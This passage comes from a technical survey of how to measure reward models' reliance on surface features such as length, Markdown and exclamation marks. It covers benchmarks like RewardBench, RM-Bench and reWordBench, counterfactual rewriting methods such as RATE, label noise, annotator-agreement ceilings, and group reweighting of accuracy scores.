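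Keeping only the pairs that match on an attribute discards far fewer pairs when the attribute is rare. About 90% of the RewardBench pairs tie on exclamation marks, so restricting the length split to those ties would leave roughly 1,090 of the 1,210 conflicting pairs, again assuming independence. Exclamation marks could then no longer contribute to the gap.

### Attributes that nobody named

A split can only use attributes that somebody thought to measure. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates the search for additional attributes. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks the code and sends faulty lines back for a rewrite.

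The program then runs every pattern over the data and tests whether it goes along with a label. It corrects for the number of tests, drops weak associations and repeats the test on 30% of the data that it had set aside. The measure of strength is the odds ratio: the odds that an answer with the pattern is the preferred one, divided by the same odds for an answer without it. A value of 1 means no association. (For patterns that go with rejection, the ratio uses the odds of being rejected.)

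Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built the collection that *UNMASK* searched. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets, and outside the subset called Ties each prompt has one preferred and three rejected answers. An answer picked at random is therefore the preferred one 25% of the time. These are some of the associations that the search found:

| Subset | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
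|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, on a prompt about personal information | preferred | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | preferred | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Section headers | preferred | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

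In the Focus subset, 75% of all answers are rejected ones, so the 82% rejection rate for long answers is only 7 points above the overall rate. The odds ratio is more informative. Combined with the 82%, it implies that answers over 300 words were preferred 18% of the time and shorter answers about 58% of the time.

The main text of *UNMASK* attributes the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but the paper's feature lists assign it to the narrower pattern in the table and list apologetic language at 25.5. If every answer with a pattern is preferred, the raw odds ratio is infinite, so 161 probably comes from a correction for empty cells and depends heavily on the number of answers.

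Refusal is also probably not a spurious attribute here. Malik and colleagues built each item in the Safety subset from one answer that declines the request and three that comply, so refusal wording marks the behavior that the subset tests. A reward model that rewards this wording is doing the task, at least when the request is harmful.

*UNMASK* includes a case of the same kind, in which words such as "excellent" passed all the statistical filters on two sets of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. The next stage removes a pattern from a text while keeping the meaning, then measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. Removing the patterns did not reliably change the prediction for any of the 13 tested.

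The editing stage needs a model to test, and the RewardBench 2 search had none, so its results describe the test set and don't show whether any reward model uses these patterns. A model may not use every pattern found in a dataset. When classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the editing stage confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT and six for its relative RoBERTa. It did not confirm the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.01) for either model, but that test used only 27 edited examples and could have missed a real effect.

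The patterns in the search results can still define groups. Each is a line of code, so it would take minutes to sort the Focus pairs by the 300-word rule and score a reward model on each group.

### When the groups differ in more than length

The main objection to all these splits is that nobody assigned the pairs to groups at random, so the groups may differ in topic as well as in difficulty and label quality. Length may also be part of what people rightly want.

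Topic alone can create an accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting pairs. A reward model with no length bias might get 95% of chat pairs and 75% of coding pairs right. If 80% of the aligned pairs but only 20% of the conflicting pairs are chat, it would score 91% on aligned pairs and 79% on conflicting ones. Splitting by length within each topic removes this 12-point gap. The *UNMASK* results suggest that this precaution is necessary on RewardBench 2, because the surface features that correlate with preference differ from subset to subset.

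Comparing several reward models on the same pairs helps show whether a gap comes from the difficulty of the pairs. If the conflicting pairs on length were simply harder, GRM and INF should also do worse on them, but their gaps are only about 1 point, compared with 17 for FsfairX. INF gets 95.70% of these pairs right, so most of their labels must be predictable, unless its developers tuned it on RewardBench, which is possible because the test set is so popular. For exclamation marks, all three models do worse on the conflicting pairs, by 7 to 20 points, so the pairs themselves may be part of the cause.

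**Is length spurious?** *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference should be independent of length. People often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and some users ask for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length in all responses can remove informative content.

This objection is weaker against group scores than against length penalties. If people value length, their votes already reflect this. In a conflicting pair, someone saw a longer answer and still chose the shorter one, and a reward model that shares this person's judgment will get the pair right. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) is an early example of the same reasoning. Because people like longer answers too, it measured GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 against human choices rather than against indifference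 to length. The models mostly agreed with people who preferred the longer answer, and much less with people who preferred the shorter one.

The reply assumes that votes are consistent. Suppose that for every pair in a test set, 70% of people would choose the longer answer. The best possible predictor of a single vote would always pick the longer answer, so it would score 100% on aligned pairs and 0% on conflicting ones, which is the largest possible gap.

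**Label noise.** Plain mistakes have a similar effect, because a mislabelled pair changes groups. Let the longer answer be truly better in a share $\tau$ of the pairs, and let annotators pick the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the lengths. The share of wrong labels among the conflicting pairs is then

$$\frac{\tau e}{\tau e + (1-\tau)(1-e)}$$

With $\tau = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, this comes to 31%, against 3% among the aligned pairs, because errors that are equally likely for every pair concentrate in the smaller group. A reward model that always picked the better answer would score 97% on aligned pairs and 69% on conflicting ones, a gap of 28 points even though the model has no bias.

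On RewardBench, the aligned group is smaller for length. Noise of this kind would therefore lower accuracy more on aligned pairs than on conflicting pairs, so it can't explain why FsfairX does worse on conflicting pairs. For exclamation marks, the conflicting group is smaller, and an error rate of 5% would produce a gap of about 4 points, roughly half the gap that GRM and INF show.

Label noise may also differ between groups. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and found that many disagreements came from different tastes in detail and format, or from different views on refusals. Pairs whose answers differ in style may therefore have less reliable labels than pairs matched on style.

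### A ceiling for each group

Annotator agreement shows how high a reward model could score. If each annotator gives the majority's verdict with probability $a$, independently of the others, two annotators agree with probability $A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Solving for $a$ gives the best accuracy that a model could reach against single votes:

$$a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

When some pairs are more contentious than others, the true ceiling is lower, but never below $A$. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a double-blind check on 5% of 1,331 pairs found agreement of about 80%, which puts the ceiling between 80% and 89%.

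Ceilings can differ a lot between kinds of pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. By the formula, the ceilings are at most 85% and 71%. If slight preferences are more common among conflicting pairs, a reward model will score lower on those pairs because their labels are less consistent.

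None of these works reports agreement separately for aligned and conflicting pairs. *ResponseRank* comes closest, reporting a correlation of −0.07 between length and consensus among annotators. Annotators thus had slightly weaker preferences on longer texts, but the correlation is with the length of the texts, not the difference in length between two answers.

*JudgmentBench* measures human choices on conflicting pairs, using its regenerated outputs. Twelve lawyers returned to pairs they had already judged, but the weaker output was now the longer one. Over 300 judgments, the share of choices for the stronger output fell from 70.3% to 43.7% (the confidence interval for the drop was 11 to 41 points). A reward model that scored 45% on these pairs would appear to fail by the usual standard, yet it would agree with the intended labels about as often as the lawyers did.

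Some of those labels may be wrong because the rewriting may have improved the weaker outputs. If being longer helps the stronger output as much as being shorter hurts it, length and whatever came with it account for about 13 of the original 20 points above chance.

Labels that don't depend on taste avoid much of this trouble. Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether answers obeyed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", and manually reviewed every mathematics item. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. For the Focus subset, they checked the method used to produce wrong answers, but not every item. Label errors would therefore be a less likely explanation for a length gap on the instruction or mathematics items than for the same gap in Focus.

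Verifying the labels doesn't make the groups alike. Short correct answers may belong to easier problems or contain different kinds of mistakes. Ruling out these differences requires constructing pairs so that the same content appears in more than one style.

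## Building pairs that cross style with correctness

A test designer can remove most differences in topic and difficulty between the groups by taking one correct and one incorrect answer to the same prompt and writing each in several styles. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) uses this method.

One of the prompts asks about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a seven-word phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, whereas the error had lowered the score by only 0.01.

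### Six answers to each prompt

The benchmark covers four domains. For chat, GPT-4o wrote correct answers to factual questions and then added errors to each one, using 23 examples as a guide. Human annotators kept a prompt only if the first answer was right and the second contained an error. For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers used known solutions or unit tests to choose one correct and one incorrect attempt.

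The safety domain has 157 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and 284 that are harmful. The correct answer helps with the first kind and refuses the second, while the incorrect answer does the reverse. GPT-4o wrote all of these answers except the harmful ones, which came from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues kept these as the most elaborate style. They had GPT-4o strip the Markdown to get a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to get a concise one. The average lengths in tokens are:

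| Domain | Prompts | Correct: concise / detailed / Markdown | Incorrect: concise / detailed / Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 351 / 423 | 40 / 406 / 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 / 172 / 385 | 29 / 183 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 / 500 / 720 | 321 / 504 / 720 |
| Programming | 228 | 503 / 628 / 664 | 488 / 623 / 658 |

(The paper's text gives 183 chat prompts and its statistics give 129. *AdaJudge* (2026) puts the total at 1.33 thousand, which fits the smaller number.)

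Three correct and three incorrect answers make nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Let $a_{st}$ be the accuracy when the correct answer has style $s$ and the incorrect one style $t$, numbered from 1 (concise) to 3 (Markdown). Then

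$$\text{Easy} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a_{21}+a_{31}+a_{32}), \quad \text{Normal} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a_{11}+a_{22}+a_{33}), \quad \text{Hard} = \tfrac{1}{3}(a_{12}+a_{13}+a_{23})$$

Easy pairs are aligned, Hard pairs are conflicting and Normal pairs are matched, so Easy minus Hard is the signed gap. Every prompt contributes to every cell, so topic and difficulty are the same above and below the diagonal. The base rate is exactly 50%, so a rule that always picked the more elaborate style would score 50% overall.

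The diagonal measures how often a reward model ranks the content correctly when the styles match, which the Chatbot Arena votes did not show. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model at launch, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. The mean of Easy and Hard is 67.8%, so when aligned and conflicting pairs are equally common, its preference for elaborate answers lowers its accuracy by about 7 points compared with matched pairs. The preference would raise its accuracy if the share of aligned pairs, $\pi$, exceeded the break-even base rate of 0.66, which solves $89.0\,\pi + 46.6\,(1-\pi) = 74.7$.

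### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models and published the top 20. Thirteen of those scored below 50% on Hard, meaning they usually ranked a wrong answer with more detail or formatting above a right answer with less. The table shows seven of the launch results and four from 2026, all for reward models without later correction.

| Reward model | Published | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy − Hard |
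|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Oct 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | +42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Oct 2024 | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | +31.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Oct 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | +24.9 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Oct 2024 | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | +34.4 |
| FsfairX | Oct 2024 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | +43.2 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | Oct 2024 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | +56.2 |
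| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Oct 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| GRM (2B) | Apr 2026 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | +41.0 |
| FsfairX, second test | Apr 2026 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | +38.6 |
| INF (70B) | Apr 2026 | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | +40.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork pairs | Sep 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | +45.2 |

SOLAR has the highest Hard score here because it favours plainer answers, but its Easy score is the lowest. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average over the three columns (about 65%), but their gaps have opposite signs.

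The April 2026 rows come from Shinoda and colleagues. INF has the best Normal score in the table, so it judges content better than the 2024 models, but its gap is only 2 points smaller than Skywork's. The last row is the baseline from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), averaged over five runs of training a reward model on an unmodified 2024 dataset. Its Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across runs, which suggests that the bias comes from the data and the training method rather than an unlucky run.

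Some newer reward models do better. Wang and colleagues describe the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the state of the art on RM-Bench for robustness to length and formatting. Its developers trained it on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. In *BiasReducer*'s tests, one of the smaller models in the series, with 1.7 billion parameters, scores 59.96% on Hard, more than the 70-billion-parameter INF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two other sets of results in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based version beats that small model by 7 and 10 points, so the best Hard score in the series is probably well above 60%.

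These comparisons need some care because papers average the domains differently. Wang and colleagues explain that the official score gives the four domains equal weight. *BiasReducer* instead weights them by number of prompts. InternLM2-7B has Hard accuracies of 19% in chat, 25% in programming, 67% in mathematics and 77% in safety, which average 58% when weighted by prompts and 47% with equal weights. The Skywork model's lead over InternLM2-7B is 2 points when weighted by prompts and 8 points with equal weights. Weighting probably also explains most of the difference between the two FsfairX rows, since weighting the launch results by prompts would raise the model's overall accuracy from 67% to 70%, compared with 71% in the later test.

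### The same reward models on collected pairs

The three reward models that Shinoda and colleagues ran on RM-Bench are the ones from their length split of RewardBench. The two benchmarks give very different pictures:

| Reward model | Length gap on RewardBench | Easy − Hard on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | +0.6 | +41.0 |
| FsfairX (7B) | +17.2 | +38.6 |
| INF (70B) | +1.0 | +40.4 |

On RewardBench, only FsfairX seems to have a length bias. On RM-Bench, all three reward models have a gap of about 40 points, and FsfairX has the smallest.

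Part of the difference comes from how difficult the pairs are. If a reward model adds a fixed bonus for style, the bonus changes which response scores higher only when the content scores are close, which happens less often on easy pairs. Fitting the bonus formula $\Phi(\mu \pm b)$ to the Easy and Hard scores gives a bonus of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the content margin for all three models. On pairs as easy as RewardBench's, the same bonus would produce gaps of about 23 points for GRM, 24 for FsfairX and 13 for INF. The prediction for FsfairX is fairly close to the measured 17 points, but the other two are far too high.

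The style differences are also much larger on RM-Bench, where a correct concise chat answer has 40 tokens and is compared with an incorrect Markdown answer of 489. On RewardBench, Shinoda and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting if the preferred answer was even one character shorter. RM-Bench also varies Markdown and the amount of detail along with length. A reward model that scored answers higher for having headings, but not for being longer, could have a gap of 40 points on RM-Bench and none in a length split.

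Confounding on RewardBench could also hide a real bias. Its safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate. Refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers, so these pairs would fall in the conflicting group, yet they are easy for reward models. On RM-Bench, the five unmodified reward models in *BiasReducer* average 85% Hard accuracy in safety and only 26% in chat. A large share of refusals would therefore raise accuracy on RewardBench's conflicting pairs and shrink the gap.

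However, confounding alone could hide the whole bonus only if GRM's content accuracy were about 97% on the conflicting pairs and 75% on the aligned ones, which is a big difference for two halves of one benchmark. The smaller and different style contrasts on RewardBench probably explain much of what confounding does not.

*BiasReducer* includes a useful intermediate case, a set of collected pairs with large style differences. It takes 1,000 English pairs from Chatbot Arena in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much Markdown, but the person voted for the other answer. Nobody rewrote anything. Here are the results beside the most similar part of RM-Bench:

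| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard, chat only | Arena style conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 19.1% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 34.1% |

For four of the five models, scores on the two tests differ by no more than 9 points, so low accuracy on Hard chat pairs isn't just a product of GPT-4o's rewriting. InternLM2-7B's scores differ by 32 points. A developer who tested it on only one of these sets could conclude that it is biased or that it isn't, depending on the set.

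In the Arena set, selecting votes against the longer answer also selects mistaken votes, because of the label noise discussed earlier, so even an excellent reward model would score below 100%. The set also has no aligned pairs, so it can't detect a reward model that simply prefers shorter answers.

### Changing the answers people already have

An easier way to build pairs is to edit an existing test set. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, usually changing both answers in the same way so that the better answer should remain better. If a reward model then changes its ranking, it has responded to something other than quality.

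Some changes follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural noise with typos, paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. Still others are specific to one domain, such as renaming the variables in a program or adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs.

In every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct answer has its result in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one has it under an "# Answer" heading, so the base rate for the box is 100%. Sorting the pairs cannot reveal a preference for boxes, because there are no conflicting pairs, in which only the incorrect answer is boxed. In their most relevant transformation, Wu and colleagues created such pairs by swapping the two formats. The accuracy of one reward model fell from more than 95% to 73%, so its original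 score had come partly from the format.

The other transformations are harder to interpret as tests of a spurious attribute because both answers in a pair usually got the same typos or quotation marks. Wu and colleagues trained a standard reward model whose accuracy fell from 93.6% to an average of 78.3% across the transformations on ordinary chat, and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. These drops show that unusual input disrupts the ranking, not that the model prefers typos. Paraphrasing, the mildest change, lowered accuracy by about 5 points in each area.

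Among seven leading reward models that score one answer at a time, the one that did best on the original RewardBench lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. This fits the suspicion that developers have tuned their models to RewardBench's wording. Such tuning may also contribute to the small length gaps of GRM and INF on that benchmark.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness (making many general statements instead of a few specific ones). For each attribute, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write a base answer and a version with more of the attribute but otherwise as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

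Neither version is supposed to be the correct one, so accuracy has no meaning here. The researchers instead reported how often a reward model preferred the altered version (the skew rate) and how often its verdict differed from the human majority (the miscalibration rate):

- Across four reward models trained on Skywork data, the skew rate was 89.5% for lists and 60.1% for extra length.
- The miscalibration rate averaged 39.4% over all the attributes. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and was lowest for lists, at about 15%.
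- Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

Lists have the highest skew rate, but they are also the attribute on which reward models and people agree most, so 50% would be the wrong target for them. For length, 60% is a mild preference, and with 100 questions the standard error for a single reward model is about 5 points.

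The problem with miscalibration is that it can be high when people have no clear preference. The reward models preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. When people split about evenly, a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with the majority half the time, whatever its skew rate. Much of the 40.6% could therefore come from pairs in which neither version is clearly better.

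### Rewriting twice

A language model told to change one thing about an answer usually makes other changes too, such as correcting typos, evening out the tone and adding its own usual phrasing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) showed how much these extra changes can matter and introduced a way to reduce the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method for their pairs.

Reber and colleagues began with film reviews and an attribute that should not affect the reward: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant, but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

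GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. The typos did not come back, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had passed through GPT-4o, and the difference between their scores was zero, which is correct.

The algebra is short. Let $w$ be the attribute under test (1 or 0), $z$ the features that the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ the features it may change by accident. Suppose that the reward is a sum, $g(w,z) + h(\xi)$. For an original answer with $w=1$, one rewrite gives

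$$\underbrace{g(1,z) - g(0,z)}_{\text{effect of the attribute}} + \underbrace{h(\xi) - h(\tilde\xi_1)}_{\text{effect of the rewriter}}$$

where $\tilde\xi_1$ stands for the accidental features after the rewrite. Comparing the second rewrite with the first instead gives

$$g(1,z) - g(0,z) + h(\tilde\xi_2) - h(\tilde\xi_1)$$

If the rewriter's accidental changes have the same distribution in both directions, the last two terms cancel on average, though not necessarily for any single answer. The method, called RATE, therefore averages the reward difference over many answers instead of counting correct verdicts.

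As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words, both the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and selected film reviews so that longer ones were more often positive. RATE found almost no effect of length, however strong they made the correlation. The method is also cheap, at about $60 for two rewrites each of 25,000 reviews.

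They then applied RATE to working reward models, including FsfairX and OffsetBias. OffsetBias's developers had designed it to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length. It looked much improved in a plain comparison of long and short answers, but the RATE estimates showed a smaller improvement and signs that it might now penalise complexity. Results on RM-Bench also suggest that the bias was only partly corrected. The gap between Easy and Hard is 43 points for FsfairX and 34 for OffsetBias, and most reward models of that period had a gap in the same range.

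RATE generally gave much smaller estimates of length effects in reward models than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of confounded tests. That goes too far, given the 40-point gaps on RM-Bench and the Arena pairs, but it fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding of a weak preference for added length and a strong one for lists. Formatting may account for much of what a length split measures.

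Length is also a difficult case for RATE because shortening an answer removes information that the rewriter can't restore when it lengthens the answer again. It has to pad the text or invent new details. The accidental changes then depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the assumption behind the cancellation. For answers that started out long, RATE compares a short version with a padded one, so it may measure the reward for padding. RM-Bench's detailed answers contain real additional content, so the two could find length effects of different sizes without contradicting each other.

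### What the rewriter changes

The answer lengths in RM-Bench show that its rewriting changed more than style. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown and keep the content, but correct safety answers shrank by 55%, from 385 tokens to 172. Markup alone is unlikely to make up more than half of an answer. The reduction was 31% in mathematics and 5% in programming. Comparisons between the detailed and Markdown styles therefore also involve a difference in length, which varies by domain.

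Changing the style of an incorrect answer can also change the errors in it. In one programming example, the task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The incorrect program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. In the detailed version, a sentence next to the code wrongly claims that the function rounds halves away from zero. The concise version has the same faulty code without that sentence, so it contains one fewer error.

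Such changes affect the three scores differently. In Hard pairs the correct answer is always the plainer one, and in two of the three cells it is a summary. If the summary left out something useful, a reward model could rightly score it lower, which would reduce Hard accuracy. In Easy pairs the incorrect answer is usually the summary. If summarising removed the error, the pair would have no wrong answer left, and Easy accuracy would fall. The checks Liu and colleagues describe for each domain come before the restyling, so they don't rule out either problem.

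Even pairs matched on style can differ in length. In chat, the incorrect answers in both detailed styles are about 16% longer than the correct ones, presumably because planting an error added text. A reward model that favors longer answers would lose some accuracy on the diagonal, and Normal would understate how well the model judges content.

Because GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, reward models usually can't pick the better one by recognising that a better model wrote it. However, this also restricts the test to errors and phrasing typical of GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose adding answers from other models, though they point out that none of the reward models they tested was built on GPT-4o. A different model wrote the incorrect answers for the 284 harmful prompts, which make up about a fifth of the benchmark. Reward models do far better in safety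 than elsewhere (95.7% for the top model at launch, against 54.5% in programming). Harmful text is easy to recognise, but reward models may also be detecting the change of author.

The same doubt applies whenever a test compares human or mixed-source text with a rewrite. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to recover the prompt from an answer and used its error to measure how well the answer fits the question. They tested this measure by having GPT-4o-mini restyle preferred answers while preserving the facts, and it ranked the original above the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. With only one rewrite, the result could reflect resistance to the added style or sensitivity to patterns typical of GPT-4o-mini's writing. Comparing two rewritten versions would help separate these explanations.

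RM-Bench also covers only a few attributes. It has no concise answers with Markdown, so the design can't fully separate formatting from detail. The matrix also doesn't test for two possible biases that Liu and colleagues describe. They noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, and they suspect that phrases such as "think step by step" could earn undeserved rewards.

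The equal mix of styles is also a choice. When a developer samples several answers from one policy and keeps the best, the candidates are often similar in style. For programming, Liu and colleagues used Normal rather than Hard accuracy to predict how trained policies would perform, because language models format their code consistently. If the policy's style drifts during training, pairs in which style conflicts with correctness may become more common.

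The mix of pairs can change which reward model scores higher. With 80% matched, 10% aligned and 10% conflicting pairs, the launch scores give Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 73.3% and Nemotron 70.8%. With 10% matched, 20% aligned and 70% conflicting, Skywork would get 57.9% and Nemotron 62.6%.

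## Reweighting and statistical adjustment

A developer can adjust for the mix of pairs in a test set without collecting new answers or discarding any. Once every pair belongs to a group, the developer can decide how much each group should count and recompute the average.

Suppose that $n_g$ of the $n$ test pairs belong to group $g$, that the reward model ranks a share $A_g$ of them correctly, and that the group should make up a share $t_g$ of the score. The target shares add up to 1. The weighted accuracy is

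$$\text{Acc}_t = \sum_g t_g A_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{t_{g(i)}}{n_{g(i)}/n}\, c_i$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of pair $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the pair's importance weight, which is the share its group should have divided by the share it does have. If a group makes up 10% of the test set and should make up 20%, each of its pairs counts double.

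Balanced accuracy is the case in which all the target shares are equal. For aligned and conflicting pairs, it is $(A_a + A_c)/2$. The average of RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard scores is a balanced accuracy over three groups. Yang and colleagues instead call accuracy on a group-balanced dataset "adjusted accuracy" and use "balanced accuracy" for the mean over class labels. The latter is of little use for preference pairs, because their label only records the order of the answers.

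### A thousand pairs

In a test set with 800 aligned and 200 conflicting pairs, weighting the two groups equally gives each aligned pair an importance weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each conflicting pair a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each conflicting pair then counts four times as much as an aligned one.

The price is extra noise, since half of the score rests on 200 pairs. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same standard error if accuracy were the same in every group:

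$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_g t_g^2/n_g}$$

with $v_i$ for the importance weight of pair $i$. Here it comes to $1{,}000^2/(800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2) = 640$. At 80% accuracy the standard error rises from $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1{,}000}$, or 1.26 points, to $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/640}$, or 1.58 points.

Subsampling reaches the same target by deleting pairs. The developer keeps all 200 conflicting pairs, randomly selects 200 of the 800 aligned pairs, and drops the other 600. The table compares the methods using Models A and B from the earlier example, where length determines half of A's verdicts and none of B's.

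| Method | Weight of an aligned / conflicting pair | Effective sample | Standard error at 80% | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 / 1 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 75% | 72% |
| Weighted to 60% aligned | 0.75 / 2 | 800 | 1.41 | 65% | 72% |
| Weighted to equal groups | 0.625 / 2.5 | 640 | 1.58 | 60% | 72% |
| Subsampled to equal groups | 1 / 1, with 400 pairs kept | 400 | 2.00 | 60% on average | 72% on average |

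The subsampled score depends on which 200 aligned pairs are drawn. Averaging over many draws removes this dependence but converges on the weighted score, so a developer who already has all the verdicts may as well use weights. Subsampling is better when each verdict costs money, for instance because a large model has to process both answers. With a budget of 400 verdicts, an even split gives an effective sample of 400. A random draw from the full set would give about 320 aligned and 80 conflicting pairs, and weighting the two groups equally would reduce the effective sample to about 256.

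For two equally weighted groups, the effective sample size simplifies to $4\pi(1-\pi)n$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. This is always less than four times the size of the smaller group. At the 99.3% base rate in *JudgmentBench*, a thousand pairs would have an effective sample size of about 28.

### Does the shortcut still pay?

In the model where a reward model goes by length with probability $s$ and otherwise judges content with accuracy $q$, balanced accuracy is

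$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[s + (1-s)q\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)q = \frac{s}{2} + (1-s)q$$

After reweighting, a verdict based on length scores no better than a coin toss, so relying on length raises the score only if $q$ is below one half. With the plain average, relying on length raised the score whenever $q$ was below the base rate.

Balanced accuracy falls only slightly when the bias is mild, though. Suppose the reward model instead adds a fixed bonus to the longer answer and would be 72% accurate without it. A bonus that produces a signed gap of 20 points lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 71.1%, because the gains on aligned pairs nearly offset the losses on conflicting ones. A test of 1,000 pairs could easily miss that drop. This is also why Starling-RM-34B and Nemotron could nearly tie with equal weights despite their very different gaps on the Arena votes. The signed gap therefore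 needs to be reported alongside balanced accuracy.

The difference between the plain and the balanced score is a poor substitute for it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, use such a measure for image classifiers. They subtract accuracy on a test set resampled to remove the correlation between attribute and label from accuracy on the official test set. For aligned and conflicting pairs this works out as

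$$\text{Acc} - \frac{A_a + A_c}{2} = \left(\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(A_a - A_c)$$

For Model A, the measure falls from 15 points at a base rate of 0.8 to 2.5 points at 0.55 and zero at 0.5, even though the model is the same. The measure is therefore useful for comparing models on one test set, but not for comparing test sets.

### Which mix to aim for

Weighting groups equally is a sensible default for comparing reward models, because judging by length alone then does no better than chance. But the resulting score doesn't predict accuracy on any particular dataset, since few real datasets are split evenly between the groups.

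For predicting people's votes, the natural target is the mix found in those votes. The Arena data had a base rate of roughly 60%, and at that mix Model A scores 65%. This figure is a fair forecast of agreement with voters, but using it to compare models partly rewards the shortcut again, because the length bonus that maximises accuracy is above zero whenever aligned pairs are in the majority. A developer who picks the model with the highest forecast will therefore tend to pick one with some length bias.

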